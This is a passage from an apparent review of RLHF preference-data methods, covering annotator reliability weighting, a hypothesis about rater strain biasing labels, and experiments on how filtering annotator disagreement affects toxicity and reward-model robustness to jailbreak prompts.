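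RGPO usually improved benchmark results. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained by DPO on MultiPref, adding RGPO raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and its win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs about which annotators had said they were least confident worked somewhat less well than estimating reliability with RGPO, giving 36.1% and 45.2%. But with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard with RGPO (77.1%) than without it (78.2%). The researchers used only labels for helpfulness and did not test safety or the views of dissenting annotators.

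All such methods learn who is reliable from agreement, so they cannot detect a mistake that annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause one. Annotators under prolonged strain may come to reward different answers, such as those that offer immediate emotional validation. In their model the gap depends on the annotator's state s, and the reward model learns from the average

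P(A beats B) = average over s of σ(gap in state s).

Suppose the gap is +1 for rested annotators and −1 for strained ones, who supply 40% of the labels. The average preference rate is 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 27% = 55%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2, so a clear preference looks like a near-tie. If most annotators work under the same strain, they will agree with each other, and a method like RGPO will rate the rested ones as unreliable.

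This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but have not measured an effect, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than compare answers. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task. Recording them would let researchers check whether labels change over a shift before attributing the changes to unreliable annotators.

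### Experiments on what filtering removes

Very few experiments measure safety, refusals or the treatment of minority views after developers discount doubtful labels. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, removing pairs with similar answers helped preserve refusals. But that filter selected pairs by how the model represented them, not by whether annotators disagreed.

The most direct test of disagreement comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. For toxicity, this produced 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers on a five-point scale. The researchers then combined the ratings in five ways, used each version to train seven language models with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of what the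 models wrote. The table shows the average change from the untrained models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Most of the benefit of training disappeared when the researchers removed contested answers, but a lack of data could explain much of that result unless they matched the sizes of the training sets. People gave different ratings to about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set probably contained only about 260.

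The comparison between averaging and taking the first rating is more informative, because each leaves one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity over 50% more than taking the first rating did, so the other people's ratings contained useful information, even though an average does not record disagreement. Finer grades also helped. When the researchers collapsed the scale to "agree" and "disagree" and dropped the neutral ratings, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

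Lower toxicity does not show that a model respects minority views. Ali and colleagues came closer to testing this in a separate experiment, where they trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, about a seventh of the full effect of training. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Losing one group's labels can therefore measurably change a model's behaviour, though the effects here were modest. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so balancing the groups would not by itself preserve the range of opinion.

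Siththaranjan and colleagues provide evidence that conflicting labels can carry information about safety. They used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined labels is not given the instruction behind each one, which may explain some of the labels that differ from the predictions of auditors' models. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

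They then trained a model on both sets of labels to predict a distribution of possible scores for each answer. The harmful answer won in 32% of cases when answers were ranked by the average of their distributions, but in only 13% when they were ranked by the lowest 1%, which penalises answers that score badly by either standard. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66% under both rankings, two points below the standard model's. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. But the improvement came from using the conflict between the two sets of labels, and a developer who had kept only one set could not have done this.
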